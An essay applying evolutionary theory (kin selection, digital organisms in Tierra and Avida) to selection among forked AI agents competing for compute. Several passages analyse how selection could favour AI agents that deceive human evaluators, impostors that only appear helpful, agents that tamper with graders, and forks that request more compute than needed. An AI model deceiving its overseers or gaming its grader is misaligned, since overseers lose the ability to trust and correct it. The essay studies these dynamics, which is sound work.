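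A wide spread of scores helps an agent over a high cut, but a wide spread in the number of forks it leaves is a handicap. The population geneticist John Gillespie derived this in 1974. Shpak, in *Evolution of Variance in Offspring Number*, gives the formula:

effective fitness = average offspring − (variance in offspring / N)

Variance in the number of copies puts a type at a disadvantage because slots are limited. After a very good round, a lineage's extra copies compete partly with one another, so the lineage gains less share than it would lose in an equally bad round. A type with a variance of 4 must average 3 per cent more copies than a type with a variance of 1 to break even among 100 slots, but only 0.03 per cent more among 10,000. If every survivor gets five copies, types that pass equally often have the same variance, so the disadvantage applies mainly where one very good result can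 earn many copies.

### Shared failures and mixed behaviour

Gillespie's handicap shrinks in large populations because the luck of many individuals averages out. Shpak and Proulx (2007) point out that shocks that hit every copy of a type in the same way don't average out, so they matter just as much in a population of any size. Forks of one agent face many such shocks, because they share their weights and often their task.

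*The Origin of Behavior* (Brennan and Lo, 2011) gives an example of selection in which every individual chooses between two actions. In 60 per cent of generations, action A yields three offspring and action B yields none. In the other 40 per cent, the yields are reversed. Always choosing A gives the highest average, 1.8 offspring per individual. But all individuals face the same conditions, so the first generation in which A yields none wipes out every individual that always chooses A.

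Now take a large type whose members each choose A with probability f, independently of one another. It grows by a factor of 3f in the generations that suit A, and by 3(1 − f) in the others. These factors multiply over time, so their logarithms add up, and over many generations the average logarithm approaches its expected value:

0.6 × log(3f) + 0.4 × log(3(1 − f))

The type with the highest expected log growth eventually outnumbers every other type by any given factor. Here the best value of f is 0.6, so the winning type chooses each action as often as that action succeeds, which psychologists call probability matching. In the long run it grows by 53 per cent per generation. Fixing the number of slots scales all types down by the same factor in each round, so it doesn't change which type wins.

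Less drastic risks have a similar effect. A type that always has three offspring outgrows one with an even chance of two or four, because two generations of three multiply a population by nine, while one generation of two and one of four multiply it by eight. This holds only when the whole population shares the risk. If each individual had its own good or bad conditions, the "always A" type would grow by a factor of 1.8 every generation and win. A group of forks can mix its behaviour easily, since a language model already draws its text at random.

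Lo and Zhao use this result to ask whether selection among AI systems could favour helping humans. In their model, a lineage is a family of AI systems that share a policy, and a generation is one cycle of training and deployment. With probability p, a shock such as a failure of shared weights or hardware disables the whole lineage. In an ordinary generation, a system that helps humans gives up a fraction c of its offspring. After a shock, humans restore helpful systems with probability s and self-directed ones with probability 1 − s. An operator makes a similar choice when deciding which agents to restore from backup after a crash.

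Suppose first that humans restore only helpful units and that the lineage can't restore itself. If a fraction f of its units help, its expected log growth is a constant plus:

p × log(f) + (1 − p) × log(1 − cf)

This is highest when the gain from helping slightly more equals the loss, at p/f = (1 − p)c/(1 − cf), which simplifies to f = p/c. With a shock probability of 0.02 and a cost of 0.10, selection favours a lineage that helps 20 per cent of the time. Helping that often reduces its ordinary growth by 2 per cent (20 per cent of 10 per cent), which equals the probability of a shock. Helping acts as insurance, since a lineage that never helped would grow faster until the first shock and then disappear.

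The full formula subtracts two terms. With k for the lineage's own capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of the human capacity, it reads:

favoured share = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − s)/(2s − 1) − (1 − p)k/(2s − 1)

The favoured share is the result, limited to the range from zero to one. The first subtraction accounts for human help that goes to self-directed units by mistake. If humans choose correctly 95 per cent of the time, the favoured share falls from 20 to about 15 per cent, and at 85 per cent accuracy it is zero. The second subtraction accounts for self-repair. Even when humans never make a mistake, selection favours helping only 10 per cent of the time if the lineage's own capacity is a tenth of human capacity, and never helping if it is about a fifth.

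Lo and Zhao expect this dependence to weaken. If self-repair produces more recovery than helping does with the same resources, selection switches abruptly from helping to self-repair. A growing AI population can also spread limited human capacity more thinly, though a fixed compute budget would limit this. Rewards in ordinary times are more dependable than rescue after shocks. If the extra reward for helpful units makes up for what they give up by helping, selection favours helping all the time.

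The calculation assumes that the units of a lineage choose independently. If they all do the same thing in each generation, the lineage loses the protection of having some units help while others do not. Its expected log growth is then a weighted average of the growth rates for always helping and never helping, so one of those two policies is best. In the example, always helping is best only if the lineage's own capacity for repair is below about 0.6 per cent of the human capacity, compared with 20 per cent when units act independently. Forks that inherit the same conversation tend to return to the same ideas, so this less favourable case may fit them better.

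The formula describes where selection ends up, but getting there could take a very long time. In Lo and Zhao's simulations of lineages freed from human control, it typically took between 600 and 2,200 generations to get close to the favoured share. At three months per generation, that is at least 150 years. They also have no record of past failures from which to estimate p, and they present their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

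### Descendants over immediate success

Agents that rewrite their own prompts or code may produce successors that are much better or worse than they are. In Harris's model, each AI program designs its successors, and humans decide how much compute each program receives. No design occurs twice, so the population moves outward along a branching tree.

The lineage exponent, Harris's measure of long-run success, is a lineage's average growth factor per round. It is the limit, as n grows, of the nth root of the lineage's total size after n rounds. Suppose one program has a fitness of 2 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while another has a fitness of 1 but its descendants have a fitness of 1.2. The first lineage has an exponent of 1 and the second has an exponent of 1.2. After one round the first is twice as large, but by the fifth the second has overtaken it, and its share then approaches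 100 per cent.

A program's exponent can't be lower than that of any of its descendants, because their descendants are also its own. The exponent can therefore only stay the same or fall from one generation to the next. Harris calls the result "winnowing". A branch whose exponent has dropped below that of the original program may do well for a while, but its share of the population eventually goes to zero. An operator who ranks instances by their latest score can easily keep such a branch and prune a better one. Some engineered searches avoid this by choosing parents according to their descendants' results. When the changes are random copying errors instead of designs, the corresponding advantage is mutational robustness, the ability to keep working despite such errors.

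Fitness can decline in this model. However, Harris proves that if fitness has an upper limit, average fitness rises to the highest reachable level under a *locking condition*. This condition requires every program to have at least some fixed probability of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and can only produce more copies of itself. An operator could approximate this by reserving a tenth of all forks for exact copies that nobody may edit.

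The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2 and the probability of locking is 0.1. Locked copies with a fitness above 1.9 reproduce only themselves, so as a group they multiply by more than 1.9 each round. Programs with a fitness of 1.9 or less can't match that. An unlocked program may have a fitness of up to 2, but at least a tenth of its offspring join the locked group, so no more than 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 remain outside. The locked group therefore takes over, and the same argument works for thresholds closer to 2. Occasional copying without locking isn't enough, because those copies may go on to design bad successors.

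Locking preserves any trait that helps a program gain compute, including deception. Harris supposes that a program's fitness is the sum of two parts, one from real capability and one from deceiving human evaluators, and that successors inherit each part independently. If capability can contribute up to 1.5 and deception up to 0.3, the highest possible fitness is 1.8, which requires both to be at their maximum. Since locking drives average fitness to 1.8, it drives both parts to their maximum as well. The Price equation already implies that deception increases whenever it correlates positively with fitness, but Harris's theorem adds that it keeps increasing to its maximum.

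This result depends on the assumption that deception does not reduce an agent's capability. Under a compute budget it may well do so, and Lo and Zhao include this effect in a separate model of human control. Honest helpers lose 10 per cent of their growth by helping. Impostors, which only appear helpful, lose 15 per cent but always pass inspection. The evaluators wrongly condemn 10 per cent of honest helpers. If the operator prunes every condemned instance, honest helpers keep 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent, of an unhindered agent's growth, while impostors keep 85 per cent and take over. If a condemned instance loses only 30 per cent of its offspring, honest helpers keep 87 per cent and win. If the penalty is below about 12 per cent, openly selfish agents do best. Halving the evaluators' error rate would put honest helpers slightly ahead of impostors even under full pruning. Strict pruning thus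 favours honesty only if evaluators rarely make mistakes or deception greatly reduces growth.

Harris's proposed remedy is to allocate compute by objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, rather than by human judgement. Agents would then gain no compute by impressing people, so selection would no longer favour deceiving human evaluators. Harris acknowledges that this wouldn't stop *reward hacking*, in which a program earns a high score without doing what the test was meant to measure. Lo and Zhao cite a capability evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which much of the activity of about 1,200 agents went into understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. Automated grading may therefore lead agents to deceive software instead of people, and it can only be used for qualities that a program can measure.

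High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. If a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, rare failures matter more than the average, and Harris's theorem doesn't rule them out. The model also leaves out communication and strategy among AI systems, so it can't predict whether copies of one agent would gain by covering for each other.

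## Whether copies gain by helping one another

Because forks of one agent are nearly identical, it is tempting to expect them to help each other freely. Close relatives in nature often do, and the usual explanation comes from Hamilton (1964). According to *Hamilton's rule*, selection favours a costly act of help when

r × b > c

Hamilton's rule favors helping when rb > c, where c is the number of descendants the helper gives up, b is the number the recipient gains, and r is the relatedness between them. Hamilton set r at one for clones and a half for siblings (Wild and West, 2026, *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*). If copies of an agent count as clones, one copy should help another whenever b is greater than c.

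### What relatedness measures

Relatedness (r) in this rule is a statistical association, as Platt (2009) defines it in a review of competition among kin, not similarity of code. Suppose a line in the system prompt makes an instance helpful, and a tenth of the instances have it. If 55 per cent of helpers' partners are also helpers, but only 5 per cent of non-helpers' partners are, r is the difference, 0.5. If the operator pairs instances at random, both figures are about 10 per cent and r is zero, even though all the instances have identical weights. If every instance has the line, selection has no variation to act on, so the fleet will go on helping until somebody edits the prompt, whether or not helping is advantageous.

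Wild and West also warn against counting the same help twice. Suppose two forks each give up one descendant to provide the other with three. Each has a net gain of two. Counting either the help a fork gives or the help it receives produces this figure, but counting both wrongly produces five.

*Kin Selection and Its Critics* (Birch and Okasha, 2015) distinguishes a general version of Hamilton's rule, which is always true, from versions that need assumptions such as weak selection. Like the Price equation, the general version fits any outcome after the fact, so it cannot by itself predict whether forks will help one another. To predict that, one has to know how many of the extra descendants will get a slot.

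### When helped copies compete for the same slots

Suppose six of twelve instances are helpers, and each instance would do 10 points of work alone. Each helper gives up 1 point of its own work and adds a total of 3 points to the work of others. This raises the fleet's work from 120 to 132 points, whoever receives the help, but the budget still allows only twelve slots. In some versions of the example, the instances work in three teams of four, with four helpers in one team, two in another and none in the third.

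| Who receives the help | How the operator divides the next twelve slots | Expected helpers (from 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Random other instances | By points, across the fleet | 5.65 |
| Teammates | Four per team, by points within the team | 5.82 |
| Teammates | By points, across the fleet | 6.18 |
| Teammates | By team points, keeping each team's mix | 6.36 |
| Other helpers only | By points, across the fleet | 6.55 |

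When help goes to random instances, helpers fall behind because they give up work to provide it and the others don't. More surprisingly, in the second row, the team of four helpers gains no slots by helping. Every recipient in that team is a helper, and help adds three times as much work as it takes from the helper. The team therefore does 48 points of work instead of 40, but it still gets four slots. The helpers in the mixed team lose out to their teammates.

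Copies might gain by helping one another if some forks moved to other teams, where they would displace strangers. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, analyzed this possibility for animals that live in patches. Applied to agents, the model has many servers with N slots each. Every instance produces a large number of candidate forks. A fraction s of them stay on their server, and the rest move to distant ones, where they have no relatives. The candidates on each server then compete for its N slots. An instance that helps produces c fewer candidates, and its help adds b candidates in total, spread evenly over all the instances on its server, including itself.

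1. Let R be the average relatedness between the helper and a candidate produced on its server. Before competition, the helper's lineage gains bR − c.
2. Of the b − c extra candidates, a fraction s stay and displace others. A fraction s of those displaced also came from this server, with relatedness R. The loss is therefore s²(b − c)R.
3. Two candidates from one server have the same parent with probability 1/N. Otherwise, their parents both came from that server with probability s², and are then related by R. This gives R = 1/N + ((N − 1)/N) × s²R.
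4. Substituting this value of R into the gain minus the loss leaves a simple condition: selection favours helping only if b/N > c.

The condition does not depend on the fraction of candidates that stay. Suppose there are four slots per server, a cost of 1 and a total benefit of 4. If half the candidates stay, relatedness (R) is 0.31, and the gain and the loss are both 0.23. If 80 per cent stay, R rises to 0.48, and the gain and the loss both rise to 0.92. Staying surrounds a helper with relatives but also makes them its competitors, and the two effects cancel. Since b/N is the part of the benefit that returns to the helper, helping must give the helper itself a net benefit, as it would among strangers.

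Taylor's *Inclusive fitness in a homogeneous environment* extended the result to plants on a grid with any pattern of seed dispersal. Help to neighbours again had no effect on selection, however closely related the neighbours were. The proof assumes asexual reproduction, uniform sites, small effects and no room for the population to expand. Forks meet the first assumption, and a fixed compute budget meets the last.

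Fig wasps provide a natural test. In many species, the wingless males mate only with females in the fig where they hatched, so brothers compete for the same mates. In some species, the males fight with huge mandibles that can sever limbs and heads. West, Pen and Griffin report in *Cooperation and Competition between Relatives* that males had no fewer injuries in species where rivals were more closely related. The theory predicts this when competition is completely local.

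*Genetic relatedness in viscous populations* (1994) shows that, despite this objection, Hamilton's rule gives the correct condition when relatedness is measured relative to local competitors. In a team of four helpers with four fixed slots, every teammate is as closely related to the helper as the competitors are, so this relatedness is zero. Lo and Zhao make a similar point about AI lineages that help humans. If the resulting benefits reach all lineages equally, they can't favour the lineage that helped.

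### Teams and larger budgets

In the third row of the table, instances still help their teammates, but the operator divides the slots across the whole fleet. The team with helpers gets 4.36 slots instead of 4, and the extra 0.36 comes from the team without helpers. Instances can therefore gain by helping when they compete across a wider group than they help. The gain is larger in the fourth row because the operator copies each team with its mix of helpers and non-helpers unchanged, so non-helpers can't increase their share of their own team.

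*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* describes an experiment with competition of this wider kind, in which simulated robots worked in 200 groups of eight and could share food with their group. After each generation, the program drew genomes from the whole population according to individual success and shuffled them into new groups. The experiment covered 25 combinations of relatedness and cost-to-benefit ratio, with twenty populations evolving for 500 generations at each. The robots evolved to share when relatedness was high enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule.

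The timing of help also matters. Taylor considers help among offspring just before they disperse. Suppose four instances on a server have ten new forks each, which work together before they scatter. The total benefit still has to exceed four times what the helper gives up, but it is spread over forty forks, so selection can favour helping even when the helper gets back only slightly more than a tenth of what it gave up. A joint task followed by a ranking of the whole fleet comes close to this arrangement.

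The examples so far award slots in proportion to work. Under truncation selection, help matters only if it moves an instance across the cut-off. If the cut-off is 60, a helper that drops from 75 to 70 to lift a partner from 52 to 62 keeps its own slot and saves the partner's. The same help would lift a partner at 40 only to 50, which is too low to survive. Since the number of slots is fixed, a rescued partner also displaces another instance, which may itself be a helper. Lichocki, Floreano and Keller (2013), in *Selection methods regulate evolution of cooperation in digital evolution*, found that the rule for converting scores into offspring can affect how much cooperation evolves.

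An operator may also buy more compute when the fleet does more work. In the first row of the table, a budget that grows with output would provide 13.2 slots. The helpers would increase from 6 copies to 6.2, but their share would fall from 50 to 47 per cent because the non-helpers would increase faster. Growth favours helping only if the new slots go mainly to the helpers' own team. In Taylor's general model, only such room for local expansion weakens the cancellation, and no site can expand forever.

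Helping could persist if new sites keep opening. *Altruists Proliferate Even at a Selective Disadvantage within Their Own Niche* (Wilder and Stanley, 2015) models populations in which altruism makes it possible to settle unoccupied niches. Altruists remained common across niches because they founded so many of the new ones, even though they lost ground within every niche. An operator would create similar conditions by opening a new project after a team succeeds and staffing it with forks of that team.

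### Muir's hens

Animal breeders have tested selection by group directly. Laying hens in shared cages peck and sometimes kill one another, so a hen's output depends on her cage mates. In an experiment that began in 1982, described in *Group selection for adaptation to multiple-hen cages* (1996), Muir housed each rooster's daughters together and kept or rejected each family as a whole. Each cage held nine hens, according to *The prospects of selection for social genetic effects to improve welfare*.

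| | Generation 2 | Generation 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Hens that died within the year | 68% | 8.8% |
| Average days survived | 169 | 348 |
| Eggs per hen housed | 91 | 237 |

Most of the improvement in survival came by the third generation. By the sixth, mortality in the shared cages matched the 9.1 per cent of an unselected line whose hens lived alone. Eggs per hen per day also rose, from 52 to 68 per cent, so survival was not the only improvement.

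Muir's 1996 experiment compared group selection only with unselected hens. A popular retelling, in the introduction to Prosocial World's interview with Muir, *When the Strong Outbreed the Weak* (2016), adds that he also bred from the most productive hen in each cage and got a strain of killers. But in the interview itself, Muir says that breeders could not tell which hen in a shared cage had laid an egg. The broader claim that selecting individuals backfired has better support. *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail* (Muir, Bijma and Schinckel, 2013) reports that individual selection from the same base population made survival worse.

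They also report that the response to group selection was at first larger than the selection differential, which implies a heritability above one, an impossible value in the ordinary breeder's equation. But a hen's genes also affect her eight cage mates, and these effects can add up to more heritable variation than is visible in individual performance. Breeders who looked only at individual records would have missed most of the heritable variation.

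Muir and colleagues tested the effect of how quail are grouped separately from the effect of how they are ranked. They bred the birds for weight at 43 days and ranked individuals using records of their relatives. Half-siblings shared cages in one line, while cages in the other held sixteen birds from different families. Weight rose by 1.30 grams per round of selection in the family cages and by 0.13 grams in the mixed ones. Mortality was 6.6 per cent in the family cages and 8.5 per cent in the mixed ones.

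In the interview, Muir says that in the extreme case, where a group consists of clones, selecting individuals is the same as selecting groups, because each bird's performance already reflects how its own genes behave in the others. An operator who forms each team from exact forks of one parent could therefore rank individual instances across the fleet and still reward helping. Ranking them only against their teammates would again cancel the benefit of helping.

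Selection among groups doesn't strictly require the members of each group to be relatives. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes an experiment in which Michael Wade formed groups of flour beetles at random and selected whole groups for large or small populations. After nine rounds, the groups selected for large populations averaged 178 beetles, and those selected for small populations averaged 20. Forming groups at random leaves fewer differences between them for selection to act on, and Muir says in the interview that random groups don't work very well.

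### Altruism and cheating in Avida

Group selection requires an operator to divide the population into teams. Helpers can also gain without teams if their help reaches only other helpers, as in the last row of the first table. In *Selective pressures for accurate altruism targeting*, Clune, Goldsby and colleagues (2010) studied how well different ways of choosing recipients work, using Avida's self-copying programs, which compete for space as well as processor time.

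Each run began with 3,600 identical programs that could only copy themselves. Mutations could add instructions for donating energy, and programs with more energy ran faster. Each donation took 5 units from the donor and gave a neighbour 50, and no program could donate more than 100 times. The team ran each version of the experiment 50 times and counted the donations in the final population.

Selection worked against programs that donated to random neighbours, even though offspring settled next to their parents and recipients gained ten times what donors lost. This fits Taylor's argument that living among relatives isn't enough for helping to evolve. When programs could restrict donations to their parents and offspring, they evolved to donate almost the maximum number of times.

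The team then added an instruction for donating to any neighbour whose code differed by fewer than 15 changes out of 100 instructions. The average program used it 90 times and donated to kin fewer than ten times. Similarity was the better guide in this experiment because sexual reproduction and a high mutation rate often made parents and offspring quite different. About 35 per cent of donations to kin went to programs outside the 15-change limit.

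A program can choose whom to help by checking for the helping instruction itself. Biologists call this a *green beard*, after a thought experiment about a gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them help anyone else who has one. The green beard lost to checking for similarity when a single donation was enough to qualify, even though it would seem to be the most accurate method. A program that donated once received as much as one that donated fifty times, so selection favoured doing the minimum. When Clune and colleagues raised the requirement to 25, 50 or 100 donations, the average number of donations rose to about the required level and no further.

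The green beard won once it required the maximum of 100 donations. It also won in a version where programs donated only to others that donated exactly as often as they did. Donors and recipients in that version differed by 53 changes on average, about half their code, but the green beard still won because they were equally helpful.

Clune and colleagues use a thought experiment about "kin-cheaters" to explain why cheats didn't take over when programs donated to kin. A mutant that gives less still receives donations from its parent and offspring, so it displaces them. More distant relatives don't recognise it as kin, so once it has replaced its close relatives, it can receive help only from other cheats. A more generous family nearby then displaces them all. Donation did remain high for thousands of generations, but this explanation depends on close relatives living in separate clusters.

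Forks with identical prompts could still differ in helpfulness if their stored notes differ, so checking the prompt alone would let cheats receive help. Checking the prompt and notes together would be closer to the version that required equal donations. Clune and colleagues built accurate checks into the programs' instructions, and the programs could not forge the results. Agents that only report how helpful they are, however, could gain by exaggerating.

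Some help consists of doing a job that earns little credit. *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor* describes an Avida experiment in which programs did best within their group by taking a highly rewarded role, while groups did best if their members covered many roles. Depending on the settings, populations evolved groups made up of one lineage or several. An operator creates the same conflict by giving teams credit for a finished product but forking only the instances that write the most code. Instances that test or document the code would then disappear, even if their teams needed them.

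### Crowding among similar agents

Similar copies can also harm each other by making the same choice. Suppose twelve copies can use either of two search services, and each service can handle six copies at once. If ten choose the first service, each gets a turn only 60 per cent of the time, while the two that choose the second always get one. If turns lead to higher scores and copies inherit the preference, the rarer preference spreads until six copies use each service. Selection then keeps both preferences in the population.

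A single type could avoid the crowding if each of its copies chose at random. Twelve copies flipping coins independently would split six-six only 23 per cent of the time, but they would rarely all choose the same service. Forks that inherit the same conversation may not choose independently, in which case they would crowd more.

In *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, Johnson (2026) studied crowding among seven agents that shared a resource with room for one to six of them. In each round, every agent tried to use the resource or held back. If there was enough room, those that tried gained a point and the others lost one. If too many tried, those that tried lost a point and the others gained one. The agents saw how many had tried in recent rounds but not how much room there was. The experiments used small language models with 124 to 410 million parameters,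 and Johnson worked out the results for identical agents mathematically.

When there was room for fewer than half the agents, identical agents that flipped independent coins overloaded the resource least often. Identical agents that learned from their scores did worst, which Johnson attributes to their moving as a herd. Mixed groups of different models fell in between. With more room, mixed groups that learned did best and almost never overloaded the resource. Johnson reports that larger models, including GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, did worse than small ones in the same game.

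However, the coin-flippers had an advantage because Johnson set how often they tried so that average demand equalled capacity. With room for two, seven independent agents that each try two sevenths of the time cause an overload in 32 per cent of rounds. If each tried half the time, there would be an overload in 77 per cent of rounds, even without herding. Part of the difference between Johnson's groups may therefore come from how often the agents tried rather than from how alike they were.

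Individual agents could do well even when their group did badly. When the resource had room for only one agent, Johnson's most complex group overloaded it in 91.5 per cent of rounds. Yet the agents that followed their model's forecast of demand won 84.2 per cent of the time, which was possible only because they usually held back. If an operator had forked these winners, more agents would have held back, and overloads would have become rarer until trying to use the resource became worthwhile again. But forks that all followed the same forecast could start trying at the same moment. Johnson's agents did not reproduce, so the experiment doesn't show which would happen.

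## Experiments with digital organisms that compete for processor time

Unlike Johnson's agents, digital organisms copy themselves, with occasional errors. They are programs that run inside a simulated computer with limited memory and processor time. No operator has to rank them, because a type spreads whenever it leaves more working copies than its rivals. Researchers can save every program and repeat a run dozens of times.

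### Tierra

Ray (1991), in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life*, introduced Tierra, a simulated computer with memory for about 60,000 instructions. Ray, an ecologist, wrote a single program of 80 instructions that did nothing except copy itself. Tierra runs this ancestor and its descendants as follows:

1. Each program has its own simulated processor. The system goes round the programs in turn and gives each a short slice of time.
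2. A program finds its own beginning and end, reserves a free block of memory and copies itself there, one instruction at a time. The copy then runs as a separate program.
3. Random errors flip a bit about once in every 1,000 to 2,500 instructions copied, and more rarely elsewhere in memory.
4. When the memory is 80 per cent full, a routine called the reaper removes the program at the top of a queue. New programs join at the bottom. A program moves up when one of its instructions fails, and down when it completes certain difficult instructions, so the reaper mostly removes old and faulty programs.

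The ancestor's descendants soon filled the memory with about 375 copies, and after that new programs could only take the place of old ones.

When every program got an equal slice of processor time, short programs had an advantage because they needed fewer turns to copy themselves. The ancestor used 839 processor steps to make its first copy. The most compact descendant had 22 instructions and needed 146 steps, which made it 5.75 times as efficient. In other runs with the same settings, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions. Programs shrank fastest with about one copying error every four generations, while populations with an error every generation or two often died out.

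Limited processor time favoured small programs only when longer programs got less time per instruction. When Ray made slices proportional to program length, lengths stayed in the eighties for hundreds of millions of instructions and then jumped to between 400 and 800. When longer programs got more than their proportional share, one run produced programs of over 23,000 instructions.

Ray's *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* describes a run in which each program's share of processor time depended on how much memory it had reserved. After fifteen billion instructions, a program had evolved that was 36 instructions long but reserved space for 72, which doubled its share. Its copying loop had also improved, from ten steps per copied instruction to six. Ray had used reserved memory as a measure of length, so selection favoured programs that reserved more memory than they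 filled. An operator who allots compute according to what each instance requests would similarly favour forks that request more than they need.

### Parasites

Some programs saved time by using other programs' code. In one case, a single flipped bit made a program treat the start of its copying code as its own end, so it copied only its first 45 instructions. The offspring had no copying code and could not reproduce on its own. But Tierra protects a program's memory only against writing, so any program can run another's code. The 45-instruction program searched nearby memory for copying code, found its neighbour's and used that.

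Ray called such programs parasites. They did not slow their hosts directly, but they competed with them for space and could copy themselves faster. When hosts became rare, most parasites had no copying code within reach. Their failed searches moved them up the reaper's queue, and the hosts recovered. Further types evolved in response:

| Length | Type of program |
|---|---|
| 80 | Ancestor |
| 45 | Parasite that runs a neighbour's copying code |
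| 79 | Host that resists the 45-instruction parasite |
| 51 | Parasite that can live on the resistant host |
| 80, with 19 instructions changed | Host that makes a parasite's processor copy the host instead |
| 61 | Program that can copy itself only next to a similar program |
| 27 | Cheat that sits between two such programs and takes over their processor time |

The modified 80-instruction hosts drove the parasites extinct, which left a population of close relatives. In that population, the 61-instruction programs could save space by relying on their neighbours, and the cheats then exploited that reliance.

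Parasites also kept more types of host alive. Ray started a population with hosts of twenty different lengths and switched off mutation. After 30 million instructions, only the eight shortest lengths remained. When Ray added the 45-instruction parasite to the same starting population, fifteen host lengths survived.

Forks that work in a common directory could evolve a similar dependence. A fork that runs its neighbours' tests instead of writing its own saves tokens and may score just as well, so forks that write tests could disappear here too, leaving no tests to reuse. Giving each fork a private directory would prevent this, but also prevent useful sharing.

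### How Avida allocates processor time

Charles Ofria, Christoph Adami and Titus Brown designed Avida in 1993. Unlike Tierra, it normally keeps programs from reading or running each other's code. It also lets researchers reward programs with extra processor time for completing tasks. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used the following set-up:

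1. Each organism has a *genome*, a loop of instructions of 26 possible kinds. The ancestor's genome had 50 instructions. Fifteen of these copied the genome and the other 35 did nothing.
2. An organism's *merit* is its genome length multiplied by a reward for each logic function it performs. The rewards range from 2 for the simplest functions to 32 for the hardest, and an organism can earn each one only once.
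3. The system divides processor time in proportion to merit. In each time unit, it runs an average of 30 instructions per organism.
4. The organism uses this time to perform functions and to copy its genome. The ancestor's copies had 0.225 mutations on average.
5. The system places each offspring in one of the eight neighbouring cells or in the parent's own cell, chosen at random. The offspring replaces whatever was there, so the population stays at 3,600.

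An organism's expected rate of reproduction is therefore:

fitness = merit / instructions it must run to make one copy

The ancestor had a merit of 50 and ran 189 instructions per copy, so its fitness was 0.26. Suppose a mutant performs a function with a reward of 2, but needs 200 instructions per copy. Its merit is 100 and its fitness is 0.5, so it reproduces almost twice as fast. Because merit includes genome length, a longer genome gets more time to copy itself, and a shorter genome alone brings little advantage.

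Avida has no cut-off score. An offspring may replace the best organism in the neighbourhood, and a poor organism may survive long enough to reproduce.

### Complex functions need rewarded steps

The hardest function in Lenski and colleagues' experiment, EQU, compares two 32-bit strings and marks the positions where they match. The organisms have only one simple logic instruction, and EQU requires using it at least five times, along with instructions that move the data around. In 23 of 50 populations, organisms evolved to perform EQU within about 16,000 generations.

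The team then ran another 50 populations in which only EQU earned a reward. None of them evolved it, even though they produced an average of 21.5 million different genomes, compared with 12.2 million in the first experiment. Without rewards for simpler functions, selection did not preserve the parts from which EQU could have evolved. However, no particular simpler function was essential. When the team withdrew the rewards for one or two of them at a time, 34 per cent of populations still evolved EQU, compared with 46 per cent in the first experiment.

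Lenski and colleagues traced one successful line of descent mutation by mutation. EQU appeared at the 111th change. Of those 111 changes, 45 raised fitness, 48 made no difference and 18 lowered it. The change just before EQU destroyed a simpler function and cut fitness by more than half. Only two organisms ever had that genome, but EQU depended on the change and stopped working when the team reversed it. In three of the 23 successful populations, EQU depended on a harmful mutation that came immediately before it.

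An operator who prunes the worst instances every round would probably have removed those two organisms. Partial credit helps an operator's agents reach difficult goals, but a strict cut-off can remove an instance that is one change away from success. The same problem occurs in Harris's model, where ranking programs by immediate fitness can eliminate the better lineage.

The first organism to perform the logic function EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and losing any one of them would have destroyed the function. EQU persisted because organisms that lost it also lost its large reward and were replaced by organisms that still had it. A line in a system prompt has this protection only if removing it lowers the agent's score. If a safety instruction has no effect on the score, careless rewording can gradually delete it, even when agents without it have no advantage.

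### Several types on limited rewards

In the experiments on EQU, an organism earned the same reward for a function however many others performed it, so a single type could perform every function and take over. Stephanie Chow and colleagues changed this in an Avida experiment described in their 2004 paper, *Adaptive Radiation from Resource Competition in Digital Organisms*. Each function used up a resource that flowed in at a limited rate, so its reward shrank as more organisms performed it. Populations that began with one ancestor split into several types that specialised in different resources and continued to coexist.

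Rare specialists had an advantage, as did the agents that chose the less crowded search service. Suppose one function yields 60 units of processor time per round, another yields 40, and the organisms performing each function split its units equally. Neither type gains on the other when 60 of 100 organisms perform the first function and 40 perform the second, because each organism then gets one unit.

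Chow and colleagues found the most types of organism when resources were supplied at intermediate rates. When resources are very scarce, specialising in one brings in too little to matter. When they are very plentiful, the organisms don't use them up, so rare specialists have no advantage. Ranking all forks on one benchmark resembles the original set-up with unlimited rewards, so an operator who does this should expect one type to take over. Having a fixed amount of several kinds of work is closer to Chow's set-up, provided that forks receive compute according to the work they do.

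### Survival of the flattest

The theory of copying errors implies that a slow type can replace a faster one if a larger share of its copies work. Wilke, Wang and colleagues tested this in Avida in *Evolution of digital organisms at high mutation rates* (2001). They evolved two populations from each of 40 ancestors, one at four times the mutation rate of the other. In 12 of the 40 pairs, the main type from the low-mutation population copied itself more than 1.5 times as fast as the one from the high-mutation population.

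The team then had the two types in each of these 12 pairs compete at a range of mutation rates. At low rates the faster type won every time, and at high rates the slower type did. According to *Evolution of mutational robustness* (Wilke and Adami, 2003), two of the faster types that lost at high rates copied themselves more than ten times as fast as their rivals when there were no mutations.

Biologists often picture fitness as height on a landscape where similar genomes lie close together. The fast types stood on high, narrow peaks, where almost any mutation sharply reduced fitness, while the slower types stood on lower, flatter ground, where most mutations did little harm. The name *survival of the flattest* comes from this picture.

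Wilke and Adami show how the mutation rate determines which type of organism wins. Suppose that a tenth of all possible mutations are harmless to type A and a fifth are harmless to type B, while the rest are fatal. If half of all copies have a mutation, 55 per cent of A's copies work and 60 per cent of B's do. If every copy has a mutation, only 10 per cent of A's copies and 20 per cent of B's work, so B wins even if A copies itself 1.5 times as fast. With that difference in speed, B wins once more than about 91 per cent of copies have a mutation.

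A robust type can also spread from a single mutant. Wilke and Adami report that its chance of taking over depends mainly on how well its slightly altered descendants do, and very little on its own copying speed.

Digital organisms often lose some copying speed as they become robust, according to *Evolution of robustness in digital organisms* (2004). They become robust by rearranging their genomes so that instructions depend less on one another. Similarly, a system prompt that states an important rule twice might survive careless rewording better, but every instance would use extra tokens reading it. Whether the repetition spreads would depend on how often forks inherit a changed prompt. If prompts are copied exactly, the repetition only wastes tokens. But in Pilgrim and colleagues' market, every new instance had a reworded prompt, so the repetition could be worth the extra tokens.

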